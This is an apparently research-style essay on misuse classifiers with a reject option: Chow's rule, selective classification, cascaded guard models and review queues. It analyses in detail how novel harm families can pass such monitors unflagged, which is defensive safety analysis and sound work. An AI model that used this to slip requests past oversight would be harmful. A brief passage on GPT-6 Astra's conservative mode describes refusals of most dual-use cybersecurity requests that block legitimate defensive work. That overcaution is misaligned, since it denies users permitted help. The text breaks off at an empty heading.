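# Can abstaining classifiers surface new kinds of harmful requests? Chow's reject option and selective classification under class imbalance

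## Misuse classifiers, new kinds of harm and the option to abstain

A misuse classifier, or guard model, scores requests to an AI system, or the system's replies, for how likely they are to be harmful under a policy. AI companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots and coding agents because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Most classifiers label every case, but a classifier with a reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, can abstain and pass a case on for a second look. Abstaining is different from refusing the user, who may still get an ordinary answer after that review.

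The simplest classifiers look only at the request. The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reads a request before the AI model does and returns "safe" or "unsafe" along with a policy category. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps between reading a text and labelling it. Its model takes in a request or a reply, together with the names and descriptions of the labels, which include 14 categories of harm. It computes a probability for each category and assigns every category whose probability reaches a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but raises more false alarms.

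The policy is a document that defines what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), for example, lists nine categories for requests, from violence to copyright violation. Many classifiers don't take the policy as input. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, and it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. Gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input along with the content, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better.

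Those labels come from people and, increasingly, from other models. The Qwen Team used over 1.19 million samples. To make new requests, they collected seed examples for each category of their policy and had language models write variations. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels of unlabelled samples, with a small set of human labels as the reference. Zaratiana and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign the harm categories to their unsafe examples. What a guard model flags therefore depends on somebody's definition of harm. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) states that its taxonomy encodes one deployment policy and that what counts as unsafe is "a product decision". When builders generate examples from a list of categories, they cover a harm missing from the list only by accident.

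### Measuring a classifier

Suppose a classifier reads 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The counts are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful (here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%). Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags (999 of 99,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful (90 of 1,089, or about 8%).

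The table does not show calibration, because calibration depends on the classifier's scores. When a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the requests it gives a 0.8 probability of being harmful are harmful. If this classifier gave 0.8 to every request it flagged, it would be badly calibrated, because only 8% of those requests are harmful.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems that screen for misuse, and its test set for requests has 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless ones. On that mix, the classifier in the table would flag about 990 harmful requests and 3 harmless ones, for a precision above 99%. The best performer in the test, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests with no false alarms. That is a good result, but 300 harmless requests are too few to show how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic.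 A classifier that flags 0.5% of harmless requests would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 300, but would raise about 500 false alarms in the traffic above. Waibl and colleagues also deliberately left out borderline requests, which are the ones a classifier might abstain on.

Overall recall can also hide a complete failure on one harm family, meaning a group of requests that seek the same kind of harm in similar ways. If the ten missed requests in the table make up an entire family, recall for that family is zero, even though overall recall is 90%.

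### Three meanings of "new"

A novel harm family is one with no examples in the data used to train or calibrate the classifier. "New" can mean different things, and the remedy depends on which meaning applies.

A new kind of harm can be a new topic under an existing rule. For example, Qwen3Guard's policy covers unauthorised copies of copyrighted work. Suppose a game comes out next month and its makers sell lesson packs for it. No training example would mention these packs, but the rule would plainly cover a request for a pirated one, and that request would probably resemble older requests for pirated books and films.

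It can also mean a known harm in a new form. Someone who wants insults to send to a classmate might ask for them as a birthday poem. A careful human reader would see that the existing rule still applies, but a classifier may not recognise the harm, because it learned from examples in other forms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure when inputs changed in length. The paper tested probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini model instead of the text, on requests for help with cyber attacks. Probes that had learned from short inputs generalised poorly to long ones.

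The hardest case is a harm that the policy does not name. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) reports an audit of 174 categories across 17 safety taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and policies. The audit found no category that covers a child who mentions in passing that something bad may be happening at home. One framework has a category with "Domestic Harm" in its name, but its definition covers only what the AI model must not say. The child is not misusing anything, but this is still an example of a harm that existing categories miss.

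Reading the policy more accurately doesn't help with a case like this. No rule covers it, so even a perfect reader would correctly answer "no violation" and can be certain of that answer. Someone has to notice the harm and write a rule before a label for it can exist.

### Where an abstained case goes

When a classifier abstains, the system must still handle the request. It can send the request to a stronger model or a person, or apply a cautious default.

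Kramár and colleagues built a system in which a probe scores every request and hands uncertain cases to a stronger model. A request passes if its score is at or below a lower threshold, and counts as attempted misuse if its score is at or above an upper one. A full language model decides the cases in between. Sending 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than the probe or the language model achieved alone, though with wide error bars. The researchers also report that such a cascade can beat the language model at roughly a fiftieth of its inference cost.

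Some cascades use criteria other than uncertainty to decide which cases to pass on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic whose first stage passes on whatever looks suspicious. In one version about 10% of traffic reached the second stage, and the final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. OpenAI's system selects by topic. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges the replies. In all three designs, the second stage never receives a request that the first stage confidently scores as harmless or off-topic, even if the request is harmful.

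A stronger model takes more computing power and time. OpenAI said safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. When Waibl and colleagues had systems screen replies, GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds per case and cost $0.95 per thousand, against 0.13 seconds and about $0.09 for Qwen3Guard. The two caught almost the same share of harmful replies, 95.4% and 95.8%, so a larger model does not necessarily catch more. It is worth using only if it is right where the small one is unsure. Users may also have to wait. An OpenAI help page says that a request may pause for an additional automated check, and that for a time the checks may cover every request from an account, on any subject. The notice alone does not mean that the company has found a violation.

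Human review is slower and more intrusive. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read flagged conversations in context and then find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. A person can weigh the surrounding conversation and a pattern of behaviour over time, which automated systems may miss. But review takes staff time and intrudes on the privacy of people who did nothing wrong, which is why OpenAI limits what reviewers can see. How many cases a review team can handle depends on how rare the harm is. Reviewers are also trained on the company's policies. If their form offers only "violation" and "no violation", they can miss a harm that the policy does not name as easily as the classifier did.

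A cautious default gives a limited answer or none, without consulting a second judge. OpenAI switches GPT-6 Astra to a more conservative boundary for accounts it assesses as higher risk, and the model then refuses most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence. The company concedes that enforcement by account is coarse and may block valuable defensive work. This destination takes the fewest resources to run, but the burden falls mostly on harmless users. It is also a poor way to discover new kinds of harm, because nobody reads the requests or learns whether they were harmful.

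Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when the expected loss from its best available verdict exceeds the loss from abstaining.

### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, it abstains because a case falls where known classes overlap and are hard to tell apart. In novelty rejection, it abstains because a case is far from the known classes, in a region where the classifier had no training examples.

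More data of the same kind will often not resolve the overlap. The input may lack the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cybersecurity requests look very much like common and valuable defensive ones. If two people send the same words for different purposes, more examples will not separate them. The classifier may also be too simple, for example if it can only draw a straight boundary where the true one is curved.

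An input can be unfamiliar to a classifier for reasons other than being a new kind of harm. Hendrickx and colleagues list gaps in the training data, inputs designed to mislead the classifier, outliers such as the readings of a broken sensor, and drift, in which the world changes after training. Only some of these are related to harm, so a detector that picks out unfamiliar requests will also pick out many harmless ones.

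Rejecting ambiguous inputs and rejecting novel ones usually require different methods. For ambiguity, the rejector uses the classifier's own output and abstains when confidence is low. For novelty, it can filter inputs before they reach the classifier by comparing each one with the training data, without using the classifier's output. An input can be far from every training example and still fall deep on the "harmless" side of the decision boundary, so the classifier passes it with high confidence. How often this happens with real families of harm has to be tested experimentally.

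Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", helps with ambiguous requests but can miss new kinds of harm. The Qwen Team trained a stricter and a looser model by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and gave the label to cases on which the two disagreed. An operator can then count controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The better mode depends on the test. On F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, the largest Qwen3Guard got 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation test, but 91.4 and 76.0 on another test called Aegis. The label is therefore useful where policies differ. But if the strict and loose models both judge a new kind of harmful request to be harmless, the request is labelled "safe".

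### The question and four answers

People disagree about whether an abstaining classifier can surface new kinds of harmful requests when these are a tiny share of traffic and have few or no labelled examples. Some think it can, because an unfamiliar request should leave the classifier unsure, and low confidence is a good reason to send a request for review. Others argue that confidence measures only the choice between known classes, so a separate detector should look for requests unlike the training data. A more sceptical group would rely much less on abstention and focus on broad training data and quick updates to policies and classifiers. A fourth group thinks that reviewers learn too little from a single request, and that people find new kinds of harm by searching large groups of requests for recurring patterns.

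## Chow's rule and selective classification

Whether low confidence can point to new harms depends partly on how low it must be before a classifier abstains. Chow first answered that for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise could make one character look like another. In a 1957 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Chow assigns a loss to every pairing of a true character and a decision. The loss is highest for misreading a character, lower for rejecting it and lowest for reading it correctly. Errors can also differ in loss, since registering a 4 as an asterisk may do less damage than registering it as a 9. The best machine calculates the expected loss of each decision for the signal it has received and chooses the decision with the lowest.

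### Equal error costs

Chow's 1970 paper uses simpler costs: 1 for any error, 0 for a correct verdict and some amount c for abstaining. Write P(y | x) for the posterior, the probability that input x has label y. A classifier that answers y is wrong with probability 1 − P(y | x), so this is also the expected cost of that answer. The cheapest answer is the most probable label. Abstaining costs c whatever the label turns out to be, so the classifier should abstain when

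1 − max P(y | x) ≥ c,

where the maximum runs over the labels. At exact equality, either choice is optimal.

The total expected cost is an average over inputs, and the decision on one input does not affect the cost of any other, so choosing the option with the lowest expected cost for each input minimises the total. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) uses this argument to conclude that, however errors are scored, a given model should abstain when the expected loss from its answer is at least c.

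Suppose there are two labels and p is the probability that a request is harmful. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers "harmless" if p is below c, answers "harmful" if p is above 1 − c, and abstains in between. If c is 0.2, it abstains when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is above 0.5, it never abstains, because the more probable label is wrong at most half the time.

The rule depends only on whether p exceeds each of two thresholds, which are 0.2 and 0.8 when c is 0.2. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that posteriors of 0.88 and 0.96 then lead to the same decision. They train classifiers to make these comparisons directly, because deep neural networks often estimate the posterior itself poorly.

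### Unequal costs for misuse

Helping someone to make a weapon is much worse than blocking a harmless question about chemistry, so a misuse classifier needs unequal costs. Let b be the cost of passing a harmful request, a the cost of flagging a harmless one, and r the cost of a review. For a request with probability p of being harmful, the expected costs are:

- pass: bp
- flag: a(1 − p)
- review: r

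Review is cheaper than passing when p > r/b, and cheaper than flagging when p < 1 − r/a. The classifier should therefore abstain when

r/b < p < 1 − r/a.

This interval exists only if r is less than ab/(a + b). Otherwise, one of the two verdicts always has an expected loss no higher than that of a review.

If a = 1, b = 100 and r = 0.2, passing a harmful request is as bad as wrongly flagging 100 harmless ones, and five reviews are as bad as one false alarm. The classifier should then send a request to review when p is between 0.002 and 0.8.

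| Probability of harm | Cost of passing | Cost of flagging | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.9995 | 0.2 | Pass |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.2 | Review |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Review |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Flag |

Suppose a request belongs to a novel harm family and the classifier wrongly gives it a score of 0.0005. The rule passes it without review, as in the first row of the table. If the request is certainly harmful, passing it costs 100, whereas a review would have cost 0.2. The review band is already very wide, since it includes requests that the classifier gives a 99.7% probability of being harmless. Catching this one would require lowering the band's bottom threshold to a quarter of its current value, which would make sense only if reviews cost 0.05 or a missed harm cost 400.

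The classifier can make this mistake even when it is well calibrated. Suppose 10,000 requests get a score of 0.0005 and five of them are harmful, as the score implies. Passing them all costs 500 and reviewing them all costs 2,000, so passing is the right decision given these costs. But if those five requests make up an entire new family, the classifier misses the whole family. Calibration describes the rate of harm among all requests with the same score, and a family can be a tiny part of that group.

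Chow's costs also apply to each request separately, so they leave out the value of discovering a new family of harmful requests. Finding one member can help developers catch many more. An operator who cares about discovery therefore has a reason to review more requests than the rule recommends, but the rule doesn't specify which low-scoring requests to choose.

The thresholds so far are for a reviewer who is always right. Soen describes a version in which abstained cases go to a second model and the total cost includes that model's errors. Reviewers' errors can be included in the same way. If reviewers miss a tenth of the harmful requests they read, the expected cost of a review becomes 0.2 + 10p. The lower threshold rises only from 0.002 to 0.0022, but the upper one falls from 0.8 to about 0.07. Above that, automatic flagging has a lower expected cost than review. If reviewers would miss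 every member of a new family, reviewing those requests adds a cost and catches none of them.

### How much error each abstention removes

Abstaining more often lowers the error rate, but by less and less. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, describes the relation between the error and abstention rates that Chow derived in 1970 for equal error costs. The classifier abstains whenever its chance of error is above a threshold t. R(t) is the share of all cases on which it abstains, and e(t) is the share of all cases it classifies wrongly.

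If the threshold rises slightly, the classifier starts to decide cases that it previously left alone. Each of these has a chance t of being wrong. The error rate therefore rises by t times the fall in the abstention rate:

de = −t dR.

Adding up these small steps from zero gives Chow's relation:

e(t) = ∫₀ᵗ R(s) ds − t R(t).

On a graph of error against abstention, the slope at any point is −t. If t is 0.3, abstaining on another 100 cases removes about 30 errors. The total loss is lowest when t equals the loss from an abstention divided by the loss from an error, because abstaining more than that adds more loss than it prevents.

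Suppose a classifier's chance of error is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Then R(t) = 1 − 2t and e(t) = t².

| Threshold | Abstention rate | Errors as a share of all cases | Errors as a share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4% | 10% |

Abstaining on the first 20% of cases removes nine percentage points of error. The next 40% removes only twelve.

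These figures include only the errors that the classifier's own probabilities predict. Suppose a novel family makes up 0.1% of traffic and the classifier scores all of it at 0.0005. At every threshold above 0.0005, the true error rate is about 0.1 percentage points higher than the relation implies. Abstaining more does not reduce this extra error until the threshold falls to 0.0005, and by then the classifier in the example is abstaining on 99.9% of cases.

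An inequality in Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970) limits how often the rule can abstain. The rule abstains only when the chance of error is at least t, so its abstention rate cannot exceed the best classifier's error rate without abstention, divided by t. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, that error rate is at most 0.1%, because a classifier that calls everything harmless is wrong 0.1% of the time. If all errors count equally and t is 0.2, the rule therefore abstains on at most 0.5% of requests, and this limit falls as harmful requests become rarer.

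Chow's relation also offers a way to check a classifier without labels. Fukunaga and Kessell, in a 1972 paper in Agrawala's collection, compare the abstention rates a statistical model predicts with the rates it produces on unlabelled data. A mismatch is evidence that the model is wrong. This check is poorly suited to finding a rare new family of harmful requests, because the family hardly changes the average estimated chance of error. Suppose the family makes up one request in 100,000 and raises the estimated chance of error by 0.5 on each of its requests. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 across all traffic, their simplest test would need about 1.5 billion requests for the expected shift to reach the usual 5% significance level. Ordinary changes in what people ask about would probably produce larger shifts long before then. If the classifier confidently scores the family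 as harmless, the average estimate does not rise at all.

When Fukunaga and Kessell estimated the parameters of their model from a sample, the error rate they calculated from the abstention rate was below the true error rate. Accuracy estimates based on a classifier's own confidence can therefore be too high, even on familiar kinds of input.

### Selective classification and its guarantees

Chow's rule needs a price for abstaining, and operators may not be able to name one. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, note that the costs of errors and of abstentions can come in different units. Selective classification lets an operator set a target instead. A selective classifier has two parts: a predictor h, which gives each input a label, and a selector g, which equals 1 if the classifier gives that label as its verdict and 0 if it abstains. Two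 quantities describe its performance:

- coverage = E[g(x)], the share of cases that get a verdict
- selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)], the average loss on those cases

If every error counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among decided cases. The 100,000 requests in the earlier example included 10 missed harms and 999 false alarms, for an error rate of about 1%. Suppose the classifier now abstains on 2,000 requests, which include 700 of the false alarms and two of the missed harms. Coverage is 98%, and selective risk falls by more than two-thirds, to 307 errors in 98,000 cases, or about 0.3%. However, the classifier still lets through eight of the ten harmful requests it missed before.

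An operator can maximize coverage while keeping selective risk below a limit, or minimize selective risk at a given coverage. Selective risk alone is a poor objective, because a classifier can usually reduce it by deciding only the easiest cases. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have solutions of the same form as Chow's rule. The predictor gives the label with the lowest expected loss, and the selector accepts a case if that loss is below a threshold. If many cases fall exactly on the threshold, the selector may have to accept some of them at random to meet the target.

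A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. In the earlier example with evenly spread chances of error, it is a straight line from 0 to 25%. The area under the curve is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, which is 12.5% here. Uncertainty scores affect the curve only through the order in which they rank the cases. Franc and colleagues show that any score that ranks inputs by expected loss is sufficient, even if it is not a probability. This makes the classifier's task easier, but a harmful request ranked among the safest is still among the last that the selector would reject.

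All these results assume that the true probabilities are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) studied which guarantees are possible from a finite set of labelled examples.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's algorithm is for the noise-free case. Franc and colleagues explain that a perfect strategy with no selective risk exists in this case. A learner can guarantee zero errors on the inputs it labels if one rule in a known set labels every input correctly. It keeps every rule that fits the labelled examples and abstains when those rules give different labels. The correct rule is always among those kept, so any label they all give must be right.

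The uncertain part is how often such a learner abstains. With N rules and m random labelled examples, the abstention rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

No training example falls in the region where the remaining rules disagree. If that region were large, a random sample would be very unlikely to miss it. The N ln 2 term accounts for every possible combination of remaining rules. For 100 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the region's probability is about 0.7%.

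Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a classifier that somebody has already trained and a given measure of its uncertainty. By Franc and colleagues' account, their method uses a finite sample to find a threshold that meets a limit on selective risk. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", which means that it can fail, but only with a small probability that the operator chooses. For a limit λ, it has the form

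Pr(selective risk ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability refers to the random draw of the sample.

A standard binomial calculation gives a bound of this kind. Suppose the operator has fixed a threshold and the classifier then makes k errors on n randomly chosen cases that it decides. The upper limit u on its selective risk is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

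Σ C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k.

If there are no errors, the limit u is about ln(1/δ)/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 cases and δ = 0.05. An operator who tries ten thresholds on the same cases has ten chances of a lucky result. Dividing δ by ten corrects for this and raises u to about 0.18%.

A guarantee of this kind covers the average over all decided cases, so it can hold even if the classifier fails completely on a small family of harmful requests. If a new family makes up one request in 100,000 and the classifier passes all of it, selective risk rises by about 0.001 percentage points, a hundredth of a 0.1% limit. Weighting missed harms more heavily increases the family's effect on the average, but that effect can still be too small to notice if the family is rare enough.

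### Where a new family breaks the derivation

Chow's rule and these guarantees rely on correct posteriors, a complete list of classes, and test data from the same source as the training data. A new kind of harmful request can violate all three conditions.

The derivation treats 1 − P(y | x) as the true probability of error. Suppose the training data contain 2,001 requests of a certain type, and one of them is harmful. A classifier that learns this frequency gives similar requests a score of about 0.0005. Then a new family adds 20,000 harmful requests of the same type. If the harmless traffic stays the same, 20,001 of 22,001 requests are now harmful, and the correct posterior is about 0.91. With the losses used above, the classifier should flag all of these requests, but it passes them because its estimate is still about 0.0005.

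Even a classifier with correct posteriors can fail to flag a new family of harmful requests for review if the family is rare and looks like harmless traffic. If the new family adds only two requests, for example, three of 2,003 are harmful and the correct posterior is about 0.0015, which is below the review threshold of 0.002.

The basic nearest-neighbour method, which Dalitz describes, can give an unfamiliar input a confident score. It finds the k training examples closest to the input and estimates each class's posterior as its share of those examples, regardless of their distances. If k is ten and all ten examples are harmless, the estimated probability of harm is zero, even if they are all very far away. Other classifiers may behave differently. Dalitz also reports that a separate threshold for each class can improve on Chow's rule when the posteriors are estimates, but changing the thresholds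 does not correct the estimates themselves.

Chow's rule needs a complete list of classes because the posteriors must add up to 1. Chow's 1957 machine chooses among a fixed set of characters whose prior probabilities add up to 1. If a mark is not a character, its probability is still divided among the characters on the list. Dalitz explains that adding an "unknown" class does not solve this, because nobody has the examples needed to estimate what its members look like.

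A misuse classifier's two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", are enough for a new topic that falls under an existing rule. The topic adds an unfamiliar group to the "harmful" class, and the problem is that the classifier's posterior for that group is wrong. The two labels are inadequate only when the policy does not name the harm, because the correct probability of a violation may then be close to zero.

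Chow's rule does not depend on how common each input is. If harmless questions about chemistry double overnight but their posteriors stay the same, the best decision on each one stays the same too. Coverage and selective risk can change, however, because they are averages over traffic. A limit calculated from last month's requests is then unreliable for this month's. Conformal prediction, which also obtains guarantees from a calibration sample, similarly requires new data to resemble that sample.

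The noise-free method is a partial exception. If the correct rule is in the set and the labels contain no errors, a unanimous verdict is right for any input. Only the limit on abstentions depends on where the data come from. A new family of harmful requests would then get either the right label or a review. But the set would have to include a rule that correctly labels harms nobody has thought of, and nobody could check that it does. A set large enough to make this plausible would also leave many rules that disagree, so the classifier would abstain on much more ordinary traffic.

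### Why abstention cannot find more than a lower threshold

Suppose a classifier with two labels and one score passes requests scoring up to L, flags those scoring U or higher, and abstains in between. It then flags or abstains on every request scoring above L. An ordinary classifier that flags everything above L selects the same requests. U only determines which of them the abstaining classifier flags and which it abstains on.

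The two groups are identical, so they contain the same harmful requests, false alarms and members of any new family. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas that make this easy to check. It treats the two thresholds as points on a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. The share of harmful cases that the classifier abstains on is the difference in recall between the points. If recall is 70% at the upper threshold and 90% at the lower one, the classifier flags 70% of harmful cases and abstains on another 20%. Together these make up 90%, the same share that an ordinary classifier would flag at the lower threshold.

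Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive an equivalent result from theory. They show that, with equal error costs, Chow's rule amounts to two ordinary classifiers, one with its threshold at c and one at 1 − c. The combined classifier abstains when the two disagree, so it passes a request only if the classifier at c would pass it. Their multiclass version implies the same for a policy with many categories of harm. If "harmless" is one of the classes, the rule passes a request only when the probability of "harmless" is above 1 − c. Abstaining when the category of harm is uncertain therefore surfaces no request that a threshold on the total probability of harm would miss.

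Likewise, Qwen3Guard's "controversial" and "unsafe" requests together are exactly those that its strict mode flags.

Abstention can still lead an operator to examine more requests. Without a review option, the rule with the lowest expected loss, using the earlier values, flags a request when p is above a/(a + b), or about 0.0099. Adding review at a loss of 0.2 reduces the lower threshold to 0.002, so a request with a score of 0.005 goes to review instead of passing. An ordinary classifier could also flag everything above 0.002, but it would then block a great many harmless users. Review lets the operator use the lower threshold without automatically blocking those users, which helps surface any new family of harmful requests that scores between 0.002 and 0.0099, but not one that scores 0.0005.

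Comparisons that leave out the abstained cases can make a classifier look better or worse than it is. Guan and colleagues tested an older method, which limits only the overall abstention rate, on a dataset of abalone measurements in which about 8% of cases belonged to the rarer class. When they raised the limit from 10% to 30%, recall for that class among the decided cases fell from 46% to 26%. But the method was by then abstaining on 73% of the rarer class, up from 30%. Counting both flagged and abstained cases, it picked out roughly 80% of the class, up from 62%. The decided cases alone make the classifier look worse at finding the rarer class, when it had sent most of that class to review. A classifier with a lower flagging threshold could have picked out the same cases.

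The proof requires the classifier to use the same score for flagging and abstaining. A second signal can change the result. For example, a novelty detector could send the request scored at 0.0005 to review because it is unfamiliar. The optimal rule for out-of-distribution inputs uses this kind of information.

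## The case for abstaining when confidence is low

A review threshold surfaces new harms only if they score above it. People who favour abstaining on low confidence expect that many will. A classifier learns to give high scores to requests that resemble known harms and low scores to requests that resemble ordinary traffic. A request from a new family may have features of both, such as the vocabulary of a known harm inside an innocent-looking task, so its score should fall in the middle. Measuring confidence also requires no extra computation, because the classifier already produces it. Since there are few reviewers, they should read the cases the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

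*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect intermediate scores on unfamiliar text. Developers can train ten copies of a classifier and average their scores to detect text that the training data does not cover, such as a newly coined word. Where examples are scarce, the copies may disagree, which pulls the average towards the middle.

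In one study, researchers trained classifiers to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, then applied them to comments from about 50 news sites, where only 2.5% were toxic. A simulated moderator, who was always right, could read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. The combined system separated toxic from harmless comments better when the moderator read the least certain comments rather than those with the highest toxicity scores. A comment that scores 0.99 is probably toxic, so reviewing it rarely changes the verdict. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review order also helped more than changing the model, so ordinary confidence already gives much of the benefit. However, the news comments contained new topics and words, not a new kind of harm. When the moderator could read a larger share of the news comments, reviewing those with the highest toxicity scores corrected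 more mistakes per review.

Operators may not need to train a classifier to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that most of the apparent advantage of language models trained to abstain comes from better answers, not from better choices about when to abstain.

OpenAI has used confidence to look for rare harms in real traffic. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found hateful threats in only 0.017% of sampled prompts and self-harm in 0.04%. To find more training examples, they combined random samples, samples with high scores and uncertain samples, which scored closest to 0.5. For each category, this mixture contained 10 to 22 times as much harmful content as random samples alone, but they did not measure how much of the gain came from the uncertain samples. They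 were also looking only for harms that the classifier already had categories for.

### How well confidence picks out errors

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested whether a moderation model's least confident decisions are the wrong ones. It used about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, and roughly half the items were harmful. The benchmarks were BeaverTails (a broad range of harms), WildGuard (including attempts to trick a model), Aegis (a detailed list of harms), ToxiChat (offensive dialogue), ToxiGen (implicit hatred of groups), XSTest (including harmless prompts that look dangerous) and Ethics (everyday moral judgements). Six general-purpose models decided whether to flag each item. Their confidence was the probability they gave to the chosen option.

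Hu then removed the least confident decisions, as if a reviewer had handled them, and measured the error rate on the rest. The last column below is calculated from the error rates.

| Model | Error rate, no abstention | At 80% coverage | At 50% coverage | Share of all errors in the reviewed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
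| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

Abstaining at random on half of the cases would leave the expected error rate unchanged and send half of all errors to review, on average. At the same 50% coverage, confidence-based abstention beat random abstention for every model, by between 7.4 and 13.5 percentage points. For all six models, the probability of the chosen option, which requires no extra computation, ranked errors better than either the model's stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 or the agreement among five sampled answers.

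OLMo gained least. It missed 54% of harmful items overall and 94% of those in BeaverTails, where its confidence also differed most from its accuracy. When Hu reviewed the least confident half of each benchmark separately, OLMo's remaining error rate was 19.3%, compared with 24.7% when the benchmarks were pooled. Its confidence therefore predicts errors better within one kind of content than across several. If an operator has a single review queue, a new family of harmful requests that resembles content on which the classifier is confidently wrong will end up near the back of the queue.

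These gains are large, but they come from a test in which half the items are harmful and reviewers read half of all items. At that review rate, the earlier example of 100,000 requests would require 50,000 reviews to find 100 harmful requests. Hu also did not withhold any kind of harm from the models' training, so the results show that reviewing low-confidence items finds errors, but not whether it does so for new kinds of harm.

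### Guard models and harms outside their coverage

Hu also tested four guard models on six of the benchmarks, leaving out Ethics because guards are not built for everyday moral judgements. The guards raised false alarms on 4% to 19% of harmless items, compared with an average of 33% for the general models. They were also better calibrated on average. But ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, while the general models missed 18.2% on average.

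Hu connects the high miss rates to harms outside the guards' documented coverage. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the model missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories. These misses are the closest example in *Safety-Flag* of a harm that a classifier's policy does not name.

ShieldGemma's confidence was some guide to its errors. Its overall error rate was about 27%, so ranking items at random would give an area under the risk-coverage curve of about 0.27, and a perfect ranking would give about 0.04. The actual area was 0.174. But Hu does not separate misses outside the policy from other errors, so these figures don't show whether low confidence would have sent those misses to review. ShieldGemma may have had low confidence on harms that its policy covers and high confidence on those it omits. Hu has released the score for every item, so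 another researcher could check this.

To compare models for a particular use, Hu weights the two kinds of error by how common harm is:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the prevalence of harm, FA is the false-positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful items missed, and λ is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest loss across most of the range Hu examined, but OLMo has the lowest when at most 5% of content is harmful. If π is 0.1% and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, as in the earlier examples, the loss per item is 0.152 for OLMo and 0.195 for Qwen2.5-32B, even though OLMo misses more than six times as many harmful items. A classifier that flagged nothing would have a loss of only 0.1. The false-alarm rates come from benchmarks with many deliberately confusing harmless items, so they would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.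 The formula also has no term for review, so it can only compare classifiers that decide every case.

### Why better calibration leaves the review order unchanged

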